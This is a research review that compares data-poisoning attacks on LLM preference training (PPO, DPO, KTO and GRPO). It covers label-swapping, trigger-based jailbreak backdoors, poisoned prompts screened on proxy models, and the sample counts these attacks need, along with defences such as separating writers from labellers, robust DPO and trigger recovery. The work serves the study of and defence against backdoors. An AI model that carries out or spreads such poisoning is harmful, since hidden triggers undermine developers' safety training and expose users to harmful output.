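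However, Anthropic diluted them by combining 137,000 prompts from the comparisons with 369,000 generated by a language model. The roughly 2,100 triggered prompts that made up 5% of Rando and Tramèr's data would be about 0.4% of such a mixture, unless the language model copied the trigger into its own prompts. Rando and Tramèr always raised the poisoning rate in both phases together, so their results don't show whether a heavily poisoned reward model could make up for so few triggered prompts in PPO. The sampling problem described above suggests that this would be difficult.

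They describe a 5% poisoning rate as probably impractical, but Anthropic's workforce makes it look more feasible. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, so one or two dishonest workers could have come close to 5%. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by checking how well they wrote, and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. When its researchers later compared their own judgements with the workers', they agreed only about 63% of the time, so swapped labels would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. Someone checking the writing might still have noticed a worker who ended every message with the same odd word. Harmful requests would not have helped identify an attacker, because Anthropic had asked workers to write them.

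*Safe RLHF* (2023) divided the work differently. It used the same prompts for the comparisons and the reinforcement learning, but crowdworkers only labelled the answers, so a dishonest worker could swap labels but not add a trigger.

Users of a public chatbot, by contrast, both write the prompts and rate the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a user can teach a model false facts or insecure coding habits. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a normal answer and a poisoned one, and approves the poisoned one when it comes up. This largely solves the sampling problem, because a model that follows the instruction gives the poisoned answer about half the time. But Hillel and colleagues trained their models directly on the ratings, with no reward model or PPO, and the changes appeared in ordinary use without a trigger. Their result makes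 it more plausible that one attacker could both write prompts and label answers, but it doesn't show that a user could plant a universal jailbreak.

### Swapping labels without writing prompts

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected that labellers can usually only rank answers, and that a strange word in the prompts would be easy to find. Their attack, RankPoison, changes only the labels. It mainly aims to make the model write longer answers, which cost more because companies charge by the token. The attacker finds comparisons where the labeller rejected the longer answer, discards those where a swap would most damage the model's safety training, and swaps the labels on the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

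A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with 5% of comparisons swapped gave longer answers than a cleanly trained one on 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% when the attacker chose the swaps more or less at random. Wang and colleagues then tried using a trigger, a common question word that already opened many of the prompts. Answers were longer than the clean model's on 70% of prompts with the trigger, but also on 54% of those without it. The share of harmful answers to untriggered prompts rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. The backdoor is weak and also affects prompts without the trigger, and the attacker needed to see the whole dataset to choose the swaps.

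*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker more access by letting them add new comparisons containing their own answers, such as one that praises a particular company. These comparisons make up 1% to 5% of the data. The attack has no trigger, so it produces a general bias, not a backdoor. The paper also replaced PPO with a simpler method called *best-of-N*, in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on the chosen answers.

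The experiments covered six subjects, including companies, with both praise and criticism, on two datasets. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of the 24 cases, where success meant that at least 10% of the top-ranked answers mentioned the subject in the intended tone and that this share had been growing. Praise spread more easily than criticism, and in 10 of the 12 praise cases the intended answer came up on at least 95% of prompts.

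The failures are more useful for explaining Rando and Tramèr's gap. The attack succeeded whenever the starting model already produced the wanted kind of answer more than 5.3% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model will probably fail unless the clean language model already gives such answers often enough. This is a serious obstacle for a jailbreak, because developers train the starting model to give harmless answers.

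### Poisoning two stages of training

An attacker could get around this obstacle by also poisoning the example answers that the language model learns from before PPO. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested this with Meta's Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They first trained each model on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed it refusing harmful requests. In some of those 4,500, they added a trigger to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. The trigger was an ordinary English sentence, which would stand out less than Rando and Tramèr's word. For the reward model and PPO, they used the same Anthropic comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, again with swapped labels on triggered prompts. They then counted how many of the models' answers to 250 held-out harmful questions complied.

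Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) gave an attack success rate above 90% before PPO, with almost no harmful answers when the trigger was absent. PPO with a clean reward model cut the rate on triggered questions to nearly zero. Poisoning only the reward model also gave a rate near zero, even with 5% of comparisons swapped. When one attacker poisoned both stages with the same trigger, the success rate rose sharply in the larger models. For Llama, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and 5% of the comparisons was enough to make answers to triggered questions clearly more harmful. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted the combined attack even with 10% of comparisons swapped.

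These results fit the sampling explanation. The poisoned examples make the language model likely to give a harmful answer when the trigger appears, and the poisoned reward model then reinforces that answer, whereas a clean one would penalize it.

They also conflict with Rando and Tramèr on two points. Rando and Tramèr, for simplicity, put the poisoned data in their supervised stage too. They say in a footnote that the attack also works from a clean starting model but give no figures, and Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect in that case. This may be because Sanderson and colleagues' starting models had seen thousands of explicit refusals and so rarely produced anything harmful for PPO to reward. The two teams also measured success differently. Rando and Tramèr compared average scores, which can fall without the model fully complying with a request. Until someone repeats the original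 experiment with a clean starting model, the 5% threshold is best read as the share of data an attacker must poison when the same data is used in both stages.

The results also conflict on whether supervised training alone can produce a trigger that works on new requests. It failed to do so in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, but Sanderson and colleagues succeeded with far fewer poisoned examples. Their poisoned answers complied outright with the request, whereas the more harmful answer in an Anthropic comparison may be only slightly worse than the other. In one Anthropic pair they reproduce, neither answer helps with the harmful request. Their test questions also came from the same collection as the training examples, which makes generalisation easier. Supervised training may therefore have failed in Rando and Tramèr's experiment more because the data was mild than because PPO is especially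 good at generalising.

For PPO, Sanderson and colleagues' evidence mainly concerns a single attacker who can poison both stages, although they present their work partly as a warning about several attackers at once. When they used a different trigger in each stage, with 1% of the refusal examples and 3% of the comparisons poisoned, the first trigger had no measurable effect on Llama after PPO and the second had almost none. Two attackers who each poison one stage and don't coordinate would therefore be unlikely to help each other. They also tested a round of clean DPO between the two stages, which largely suppressed the first backdoor, and the poisoned reward model did not restore it.

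### Separating writers from labellers

Rando and Tramèr mention, but did not test, a simple defence in which one person writes the prompt and another ranks the answers. Suppose a group of attackers writes 5% of the prompts and does 5% of the labelling, and the developer assigns prompts to labellers at random. The attackers then label only 5% of their own triggered prompts, or 0.25% of all comparisons. Honest labellers rank answers to the other 95% of the triggered prompts and mostly mark the safer answer as better, which teaches the reward model to ignore the trigger. To reverse the ranking, the attackers would have to swap more labels on triggered prompts than honest labellers get right, which would require doing about half of all the labelling.

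Random assignment is essential because an attacker who can choose which items to label can search for the trigger and take those prompts. Separation also gives less protection against attacks like RankPoison, whose trigger is already common and whose target is a quality that honest labellers aren't judging. Wang and colleagues tested RankPoison on harmlessness labels, so the swaps had less honest opinion about length to overcome. They also tried removing the 5% of training comparisons with the highest loss, which should catch many swapped labels. This reduced the share of longer answers from 73% to 65% but raised the share of harmful ones from 9.9% to 12.0%.

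Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend a different separation, in which the reward model's data and the example answers come from different sources. When they ranked a poisoned language model's answers with a clean reward model, it seldom chose the answers the attacker wanted unless most of them were already of that kind. Sanderson and colleagues' results support this advice, as long as no single attacker can reach both sources. Developers could also avoid human preferences where a rule can check the answers. Sanderson and colleagues consider GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning for that reason, although Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor in such training through the prompts.

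If a backdoor gets through anyway, a developer might try to recover the trigger from the finished model. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to recover triggers from five LLaMA-2 7B models, each with a different trigger. One of the 12 entrants found one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. The two best entries relied on comparing the five models' internal representations of each token, since training had shifted the tokens in each model's own trigger by an unusual amount. A developer would rarely have several models that share a starting point but have different triggers. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the preference comparisons to make the backdoors strong, five times the rate Rando and Tramèr had needed, and gave hints about what the triggers looked like.

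## Is preference poisoning easier when no separate reward model is trained?

Under PPO, an attacker who mislabels comparisons has to corrupt the reward model, and the language model then has to generate the answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO removes both steps by training the language model directly on the comparisons. This greatly helps an attacker who can read the whole dataset and train a copy of the victim's model. An attacker who picks comparisons to poison at random still seems to need about as many poisoned comparisons as under PPO.

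### What DPO removes from the attacker's path

For each preference pair, DPO minimises −log σ(margin). The *margin* is β times the amount by which the preferred answer's log-probability has risen more than the rejected answer's since the start of training, so it starts at zero. Each update pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight of β × σ(−margin). Every pair, honest or poisoned, therefore starts with a weight of β/2, and this weight shrinks as the model learns the pair.

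This weight doesn't depend on how often the model would write the answer on its own. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 10,000. With the 2,100 triggered prompts that made up 5% of Rando and Tramèr's data, PPO would probably never sample such an answer, so it could not reinforce it. DPO takes the answer from the dataset and starts reinforcing it immediately. A labeller who swaps the two answers changes the language model's loss directly, rather than through a separate reward model.

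DPO also has a drawback for the attacker. During PPO, a corrupted reward model can score thousands of new answers, but DPO learns only from stored pairs, so whether the backdoor works on other prompts depends on how the language model generalises from those pairs.

### Choosing which pairs to poison

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack with DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, using the same Anthropic comparisons and three 7-billion-parameter models. When they picked the poisoned pairs at random, they needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data, about as much as under PPO. The two methods also gave similar results in a direct comparison at 10% poisoning.

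They then chose which pairs to poison by training a clean copy of the model with DPO, ranking every pair by the copy's margin in favor of the honest answer, and poisoning the pairs with the largest margins. The table shows how much more harmful the trigger made the answers after five passes through the data, as scored by a clean reward model.

| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% chosen | 1% chosen | 4% random | 5% random |
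|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs at random did almost nothing, while poisoning 0.5% with chosen pairs had a clear effect on all three models, though a smaller one than poisoning 4% at random. The claim that 0.5% is enough rests mainly on Llama, for which GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of these last two attacks almost equally (3.42 and 3.43 on a scale of 1 to 5). The attack with chosen pairs also took several passes to reach that rating. After two, Llama's rating at 0.5% was 2.09 with chosen pairs and 1.99 with random ones.

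Choosing pairs this way requires far more access than labelling does. The attacker must read the whole dataset, train a copy of the model and be able to alter any pair, whereas a labeller who handles 4% of the comparisons can choose only among those. The attacker also has to copy the right model, because the top-ranked pairs differ between models. Mistral's and Gemma's top 0.5% of pairs overlapped by 22%, and Llama's had almost nothing in common with either.

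Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it from this kind of selection, because Rando and Tramèr gained little by choosing the most harmful conversations. The comparison is indirect, since Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't try their own selection method with PPO. Their method may work partly because it finds pairs in which one answer is a clear refusal and the other is plainly harmful, and such pairs could also help an attacker under PPO.

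The attack was much harder without a trigger to set the poisoned pairs apart, because clean comparisons on similar prompts contradict them. Even when the attacker chose which pairs to poison, it required poisoning about 25% of the data, which had roughly the same effect as poisoning 50% at random.

### Learning a ranking without producing the answer

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers attackers who offer training data that raises a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use it. Most of the experiments used supervised training, but one used DPO with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the target behavior was giving a negative opinion of AI that the user hadn't asked for. In each poisoned pair, the two answers gave similar information, but only the preferred one expressed that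 opinion.

Before DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and after one pass it did so in 98.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. Yet on new prompts about AI, Pythia expressed the negative opinion only 30% of the time and Qwen, which had learned the ranking slightly better, only 7%, up from 1% each. Qwen's score on a helpfulness benchmark also rose by 18 points, so the poisoned data would have looked worth buying.

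Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because DPO rewards only relative preference. For example, with β at 0.1, if training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the rejected answer's by 25, the margin is 0.1 × 30 = 3. If training instead lowers them by 5 and 35 respectively, the margin and loss are the same. The model has learned the ranking equally well in the second case, but the attacker's answer has become less likely. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair.

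Even when the preferred answer becomes more likely, it competes with every other possible answer. Raising its probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 can move it above the rejected answer, but users will still almost never see it.

Generalisation may also matter, because Wu and colleagues measured the ranking on pairs from the training data but the opinions on new prompts. The models may have memorised the pairs. Testing the ranking on new pairs would separate the two explanations. The figures also come from single training runs.

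### Triggers made of a kind of request

A trigger such as "any prompt about AI" can occur in ordinary use, so the attacker need not be present. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor that activates when a user makes a violent request in angry language. They had GPT-4.1 write about 5,000 angry sentences, grouped them by similarity and picked a representative sentence from each group. They then added these sentences to violent requests in Anthropic's data and swapped the preference labels. They tested the backdoor with angry sentences the model had never seen.

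With 10% of the data poisoned, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an anger trigger gave harmful answers to 86% of these new angry requests. A model poisoned with a fixed word as its trigger gave them to 51%, although its training had not linked anger with harmful answers. That 51% roughly measures how often a model with a different backdoor complies anyway, so the anger trigger probably accounts for about 35 percentage points of the 86%. At 1% poisoning, the figures were 72% and 48%.

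Dutta and colleagues also ran the attack with PPO, which makes theirs one of the few direct comparisons. The table shows how often a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave harmful answers to new angry requests.

| Trigger used in training | 1% poisoned, DPO | 1% poisoned, PPO | 10% poisoned, DPO | 10% poisoned, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | 38.8% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.3% |
| Representative angry sentences | 61.7% | 57.3% | 76.0% | 69.2% |

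They conclude that DPO is more susceptible than PPO. For the angry sentences, the difference is 4 to 7 points, much smaller than the effect of changing the trigger. On requests containing the fixed word, DPO had the higher rate at 1% poisoning, but PPO had the higher rate at 10%.

These success rates are much higher than those in Wu and colleagues' DPO experiment. One likely reason is that Dutta and colleagues also put their poisoned data into the supervised stage before DPO, whereas Wu and colleagues started from models with clean supervised training. In the PPO experiments from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, described in the previous section, poisoning the supervised stage as well as the comparisons sharply raised the success rate in the larger models.

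A trigger based on meaning is also harder to remove. When language models paraphrased the poisoned examples in Wu and colleagues' supervised experiments, rare words used as triggers disappeared completely, while the AI topic survived in more than 99% of cases. Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defences on a small Llama model that gave harmful answers to 76% of new angry requests. Five left the rate above 70%. The sixth, which merges the model's weights with another model's, lowered it to 53%.

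### An attacker who can only rate answers

The attacker in Dutta and colleagues' study edits prompts and swaps labels. An ordinary user who rates a chatbot's answers has less control, because the model writes every answer. Hillel and colleagues worked around this limit by asking the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a poisoned one. GPT-5 gave the poisoned answer 43% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 47% of the time.

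Their main experiments trained another 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. They used *Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from separate good and bad ratings, which makes it suitable for feedback from thumbs-up buttons. One aim was to teach the model that an imaginary animal exists, and when the model had to choose between two statements, its share of false answers rose from 5% to 65%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%.

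When the researchers asked open questions instead, the model's answers reflected its knowledge from before the training. In a preliminary run on the imaginary animal, with 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned, only 16% of answers contained the false claim. This resembles the gap Wu and colleagues found, in that picking the attacker's answer from two options was much easier than producing it.

The exception was insecure code, where the attacker approved programs that skip the check on a website's security certificate, and the trained model then wrote such programs in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this was easier because the model could already write such code, so training only had to make it do so more often. *Best-of-Venom* similarly found that attacks through a reward model succeeded when the language model already gave, often enough, the kind of answer the attacker wanted.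 Training directly on preferences removes the need to sample that answer during training, but the model still has to produce it afterwards.

The same attack about the imaginary animal was much weaker with DPO than with KTO. The false statement's share was 11% in the two-way choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with the 65% above. For now, the evidence that someone with only a thumbs-up button can change a model is much stronger for KTO than for DPO.

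### How many comparisons are enough in theory

Mathematical work on this question mostly assumes a *log-linear* model, in which a fixed function turns each prompt and answer into a list of numerical features and training changes only the weight on each feature. Training a real language model changes the features as well, so the results below are not guaranteed to hold there. They also concern an attacker who wants the model to match a complete target policy, not one who wants a backdoor.

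In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who adds comparisons to an honest dataset. They proved that the attacker can always succeed with a number of additions that grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset, though a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

They also found that the further the target is from the starting model, the better DPO resists poisoning relative to RLHF. This seems to contradict the idea that DPO is easier to poison, but it is weak evidence. The proof relies on an extra penalty for changing the weights, which the DPO loss above lacks, and the result becomes uninformative when the honest dataset is large.

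Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, use the fact that swapping a pair's label changes the gradient of the loss by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. Let m be the pair's margin and v the difference between the two answers' features. An honest pair contributes −β(1 − σ(m))v to the gradient, and the same pair with its label swapped contributes βσ(m)v, so the swap always adds βv. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every swap before training and look for the smallest set that adds up to the required change.

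If every feature vector has length at most 1, each swapped label shifts the gradient by at most 2β. With β = 0.1, an attacker who needs a total shift of 20 must swap at least 100 labels. The number also depends on whether the swaps shift the gradient in the same direction. A hundred equal shifts add up to 100 times a single shift if they all point the same way, but only 10 times if they are at right angles to each other, so a dataset of varied comparisons is harder to poison. Yang, Xu and Lai use the way shifts add up to give conditions under which no attack with a given number of swaps can reach its target.

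Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, show how an attacker can achieve the same effect as an existing attack by swapping fewer labels. Different sets of swapped labels can lead to the same reward model, so the attacker can search for the smallest set. The reduction is greatest when the reward model has few features compared with the number of comparisons, which is common in practice. Their proof assumes the attacker can change the probability of each label by any fraction, but a real labeller can only swap a label or leave it unchanged.

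Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, so a large dataset may protect a model less than Nika and colleagues' result might suggest. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, their model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They suggest that ordinary ratings rarely concern the attacker's subject and so do little to counteract the poisoned ones. The same reasoning should apply to a trigger that honest comparisons seldom contain.

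### What robust DPO guarantees

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, base a defence on the fixed shift βv. Its length measures how much damage swapping a pair's label could do. Swapping the label doesn't change that length, so an attacker can't use swaps to hide a pair. The developer chooses a number K, removes the K pairs with the longest shifts and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the most influential ones less weight. Neither version identifies which labels the attacker swapped.

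If the attacker has swapped at most K labels, the training gradient stays within a known distance of the gradient for the full clean dataset. If the weights also stay within a bounded region during training, the final model stays within a known distance of the one trained on clean data, however long training lasts. The proofs again assume a log-linear model.

The drawback is that the developer discards influential pairs, most of which may be honest. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and K is 50. The 50 longest shifts average 0.15, and the next longest is 0.10. Without the defence, 50 swaps could move the average slope by at most 50 × 0.15 / 1,000 = 0.0075. After trimming, they could move it by at most 50 × 0.10 / 950, or about 0.0053. But removing the 50 pairs could itself move the slope by up to 0.0125, according to the paper's general formula. The combined bound is then about 0.018, which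 is looser than the 0.0075 bound without the defence.

The actual loss from removing honest pairs may be much smaller than this limit. In Yang, Xu and Lai's experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker had swapped the most influential pairs. The developer still has to guess K. The guarantee doesn't hold if K is too low, and the developer discards more honest data than necessary if it is too high. The guarantee also covers only swapped labels on existing pairs. It doesn't cover an attacker who also adds a trigger to the prompts, as Rando and Tramèr's labeller did, because the trigger changes the features.

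## Can poisoned prompts alone plant a backdoor when a rule checks the answers?

In April 2026, Guo and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in models trained with GRPO by adding 200 prompts to the training set, without changing the program that checked the answers. In June, Sanderson and colleagues called GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", because nobody ranks the answers when a rule checks them, so an attacker has no preference labels to swap. That reasoning doesn't rule out attacks that poison the prompts.

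Both papers can be right because they consider attackers with different access. Sanderson and colleagues consider an attacker who corrupts preference labels while a trusted company runs the training. The attacker in Guo and colleagues' paper writes prompts, and so has write access to the observation.

The robustness also comes from the rule, not from GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, used scores from a trained reward model. If a developer ran GRPO with a reward model fitted to human comparisons, swapped labels would matter again. A rule still depends on a kind of outside label, the answer key that comes with every training item, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that wrong keys do real damage. In the attack by Guo and colleagues, the key is correct and the checker applies it correctly, but the model still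 learns to give harmful answers.

### How a correct reward reinforces a harmful answer

Each poisoned item combines an ordinary problem, such as a maths question, with an unrelated harmful request. The surrounding text leads the model to answer both or neither. The rule checks only the answer to the ordinary problem, so a model that refuses before solving it scores 0, while one that complies and solves it correctly scores 1.

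GRPO turns these scores into advantages. For a group of G answers to the same prompt with rewards r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Guo and colleagues used groups of eight. Suppose one answer complies and solves the problem while the other seven refuse. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal −0.38. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on which convention a developer uses for the standard deviation. With the sample version the figures are +2.47 and −0.35.) The paper describes refusals as earning negative rewards, but the rule only has to return 0, and subtracting the group's mean makes the advantage negative.

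With k successes in the group, each success has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure has an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). The last column below sums the positive advantages, which roughly measures how strongly one group pushes the model towards the rewarded behaviour.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
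| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Some versions of GRPO, such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When all eight answers refuse, every advantage is zero, so only the penalty remains, and it pulls the model back towards refusing.

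Dividing by the standard deviation helps the attacker early on. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this step. With Dr. GRPO, a lone success in eight would have an advantage of 0.875, about a third of its value with the division. Guo and colleagues didn't test this variant, so it's unclear whether it would slow the attack.

The rule would also give a score of 1 to an answer that solved the maths and declined only the harmful request, and GRPO would reinforce that answer as strongly as the harmful one. The attack therefore relies on the prompt to steer the model away from such answers. A model that reliably treated the two parts of the prompt separately would probably resist the attack.

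Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied a related problem: a faulty checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. Whether training made the phrase more common depended mainly on how often the model used it at the start and on whether answers containing it tended to be correct anyway. Guo and colleagues' prompts artificially create the link with correctness, because in a poisoned group the harmful answers are the ones that contain the maths solution. It is harder to arrange for the model to give such answers often before training.

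### Why the harmful answer has to turn up in sampling

GRPO can reinforce a behavior only if it appears in the model's own answers. Guo and colleagues trained for five passes, so 200 poisoned prompts produce 1,000 groups of eight answers, or 8,000 answers in total. If the model complied and solved the problem once in 10,000 answers, the run would contain 0.8 successes on average, and the attack would most likely never begin. At one in 100, about 77 of the 1,000 groups would contain a success, and at one in 20, about 340 would. These estimates assume a fixed probability, but during training each success raises the chance of another.

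Larger groups would help the attacker. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. If one answer in 100 succeeded, 47% of groups that size would contain at least one success, compared with 8% of groups of eight. Sampling more answers helps the model learn from hard problems, but it also makes rare harmful answers more likely to appear.

Safety training makes such answers rare without removing them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models, with no attempt at persuasion. Qwen2.5-7B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, 63.9% of them drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. So these models can often produce a harmful answer for training to reinforce, but each poisoned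 prompt in Guo and colleagues' training gets only 40 tries, far fewer than 10,000.

The prompt has to get the model to produce the harmful answer more often. Guo and colleagues observed that simply telling a model to give that answer often backfires, because it sets off the safety training. Their trigger is instead a long passage of rules and worked examples that makes the model somewhat more likely to comply. It resembles the random-choice trick in Hilel and colleagues' attack on user ratings.

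They also screened their prompts by trying candidate items on several Llama 3 models, which stood in for the unknown victim. They kept only items that had drawn answers both harmful and mathematically correct, and preferred those with mixed results. The total push in the table equals G times the standard deviation of the rewards, so GRPO also learns most from items with mixed results.

Both steps increased the attack's success in the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three public collections of harmful requests, the full attack had a success rate of 65%. The rate fell to 48% without the preference for mixed results, and to 23% without the check that the items had worked on other models. The same trigger had almost exactly that 23% success rate on a model that had never been poisoned. Training on the 200 unchecked prompts seems to have had almost no effect, presumably because most groups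 contained no success.

An attacker therefore needs similar models to practise on as well as the ability to submit prompts. They do not need the victim's own model, since the items chosen with Llama 3 worked about as well on Mistral and the smallest Qwen model as on Llama 3 itself.

### What 200 prompts achieved

Guo and colleagues attacked five models during training on maths, science or programming. They added 200 poisoned items to each clean training set of 8,000, 13,000 or 10,000 items, so the poisoned items made up between 1.5% and 2.4% of the total. The last two columns give accuracy on maths benchmarks after training with and without the poisoned items.

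| Model | ASR before training | ASR, maths | ASR, science | ASR, code | Maths accuracy, clean | Maths accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
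| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

On average, the attack success rate rose from 14% to 69%. (The abstract gives a 73% loss of safety, which is hard to derive from these results.) The poisoned models learned maths as well as the clean ones, and the overall reward looked normal during training, so a developer watching it would have had no warning. Within the Qwen family, the larger models were slightly more resistant, but 14 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the trend is too weak to predict what would happen in a much larger model.

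The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the data. When Guo and colleagues changed the amount of clean data and kept the poisoned items fixed, the attack success rate stayed about the same. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 66.5% when it trained on the 200 poisoned maths items alone and 67.1% with 8,000 clean problems added. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining. A likely reason for Guo and colleagues' result is that ordinary maths problems contain no harmful requests, so training on them never rewards a refusal. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, training on the clean prompts did reward refusals, and the attacker had to poison 5% of the data. Mixing some safety training into the maths would presumably make the attack harder, but Guo and colleagues didn't try this.

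### A learned backdoor or a persuasive prompt?

The trigger is text that encourages the model to comply, so some of its success could come from persuasion that would work on any model. Guo and colleagues define the attack success rate for triggered requests, so their figures from before training should include the trigger, but the one for Qwen2.5-7B apparently doesn't. The 13.9% in the main results matches the untouched model's average score without the trigger in a separate test. With the trigger, the untouched model scored 23.5% in that test, which is the fairer baseline.

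Three automatic judges scored the same test, and the table averages each judge's results over the three collections of requests. StrongReject scores how harmful the answers are, and the other two measure the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Judge | Untouched model, no trigger | Untouched model, trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 14.0% | 23.5% | 65.2% |
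| HarmBench | 19.6% | 21.8% | 55.7% |
| StrongReject | 14.4 | 10.4 | 37.5 |

By the JailbreakBench judge's scores, persuasion accounts for about 10 of the 51 points and training for about 42. By the other two judges' scores, the trigger has little effect on an unpoisoned model, or even makes its answers less harmful, so almost the whole effect comes from training. The backdoor is therefore mostly learned, though the trigger persuades the model a little even without that training.

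There is no clear control for the possibility that ordinary maths training might make a model more willing to follow long instructions, including the trigger's. Guo and colleagues report 15.6% for a Qwen2.5-7B trained only on clean maths, which would settle this if they measured it with the trigger present. But the figure is so close to the 13.9% that they may have left the trigger out there too.

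The researchers sampled eight answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, so the attack success rates don't show how often a single answer is harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that one success among repeated samples doesn't mean that all the answers succeed. If every request had the same chance of a harmful answer, a rate of 67% over eight independent tries would need only a 13% chance on each. If the model always complied with some requests and never with others, the chance on a single try would average 67%. The true figure must lie between the two, and Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest it is near the middle of the range, since the average harmfulness of Qwen2.5-7B's answers rose from 0.05 to 0.35. An attacker who can try again will get a harmful answer to most requests, but this backdoor is much less dependable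 than the ones in games, where SleeperNets produced the target action every time.

Guo and colleagues measured stealth on different tests, which score a model on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.0% before training, 33.5% after clean maths training and 33.2% after poisoned training, so poisoning apparently made little difference. However, a starting score of 35% leaves limited room to notice a decline, and a test on the same harmful requests without the trigger would have been more convincing.

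### How far the backdoor reaches

The backdoor also worked on kinds of request that the poisoned prompts didn't cover. On two collections of requests for harmful actions by software agents and for malicious code, the attack success rate was 2.83 times as high as before. In a separate comparison, it rose from 21.7% to 81.9%, a larger increase. The 81.9% is also unexpectedly higher than the 68.9% on familiar kinds of request. That comparison is labeled Qwen2.5-3B but uses the 7B model's starting rate, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

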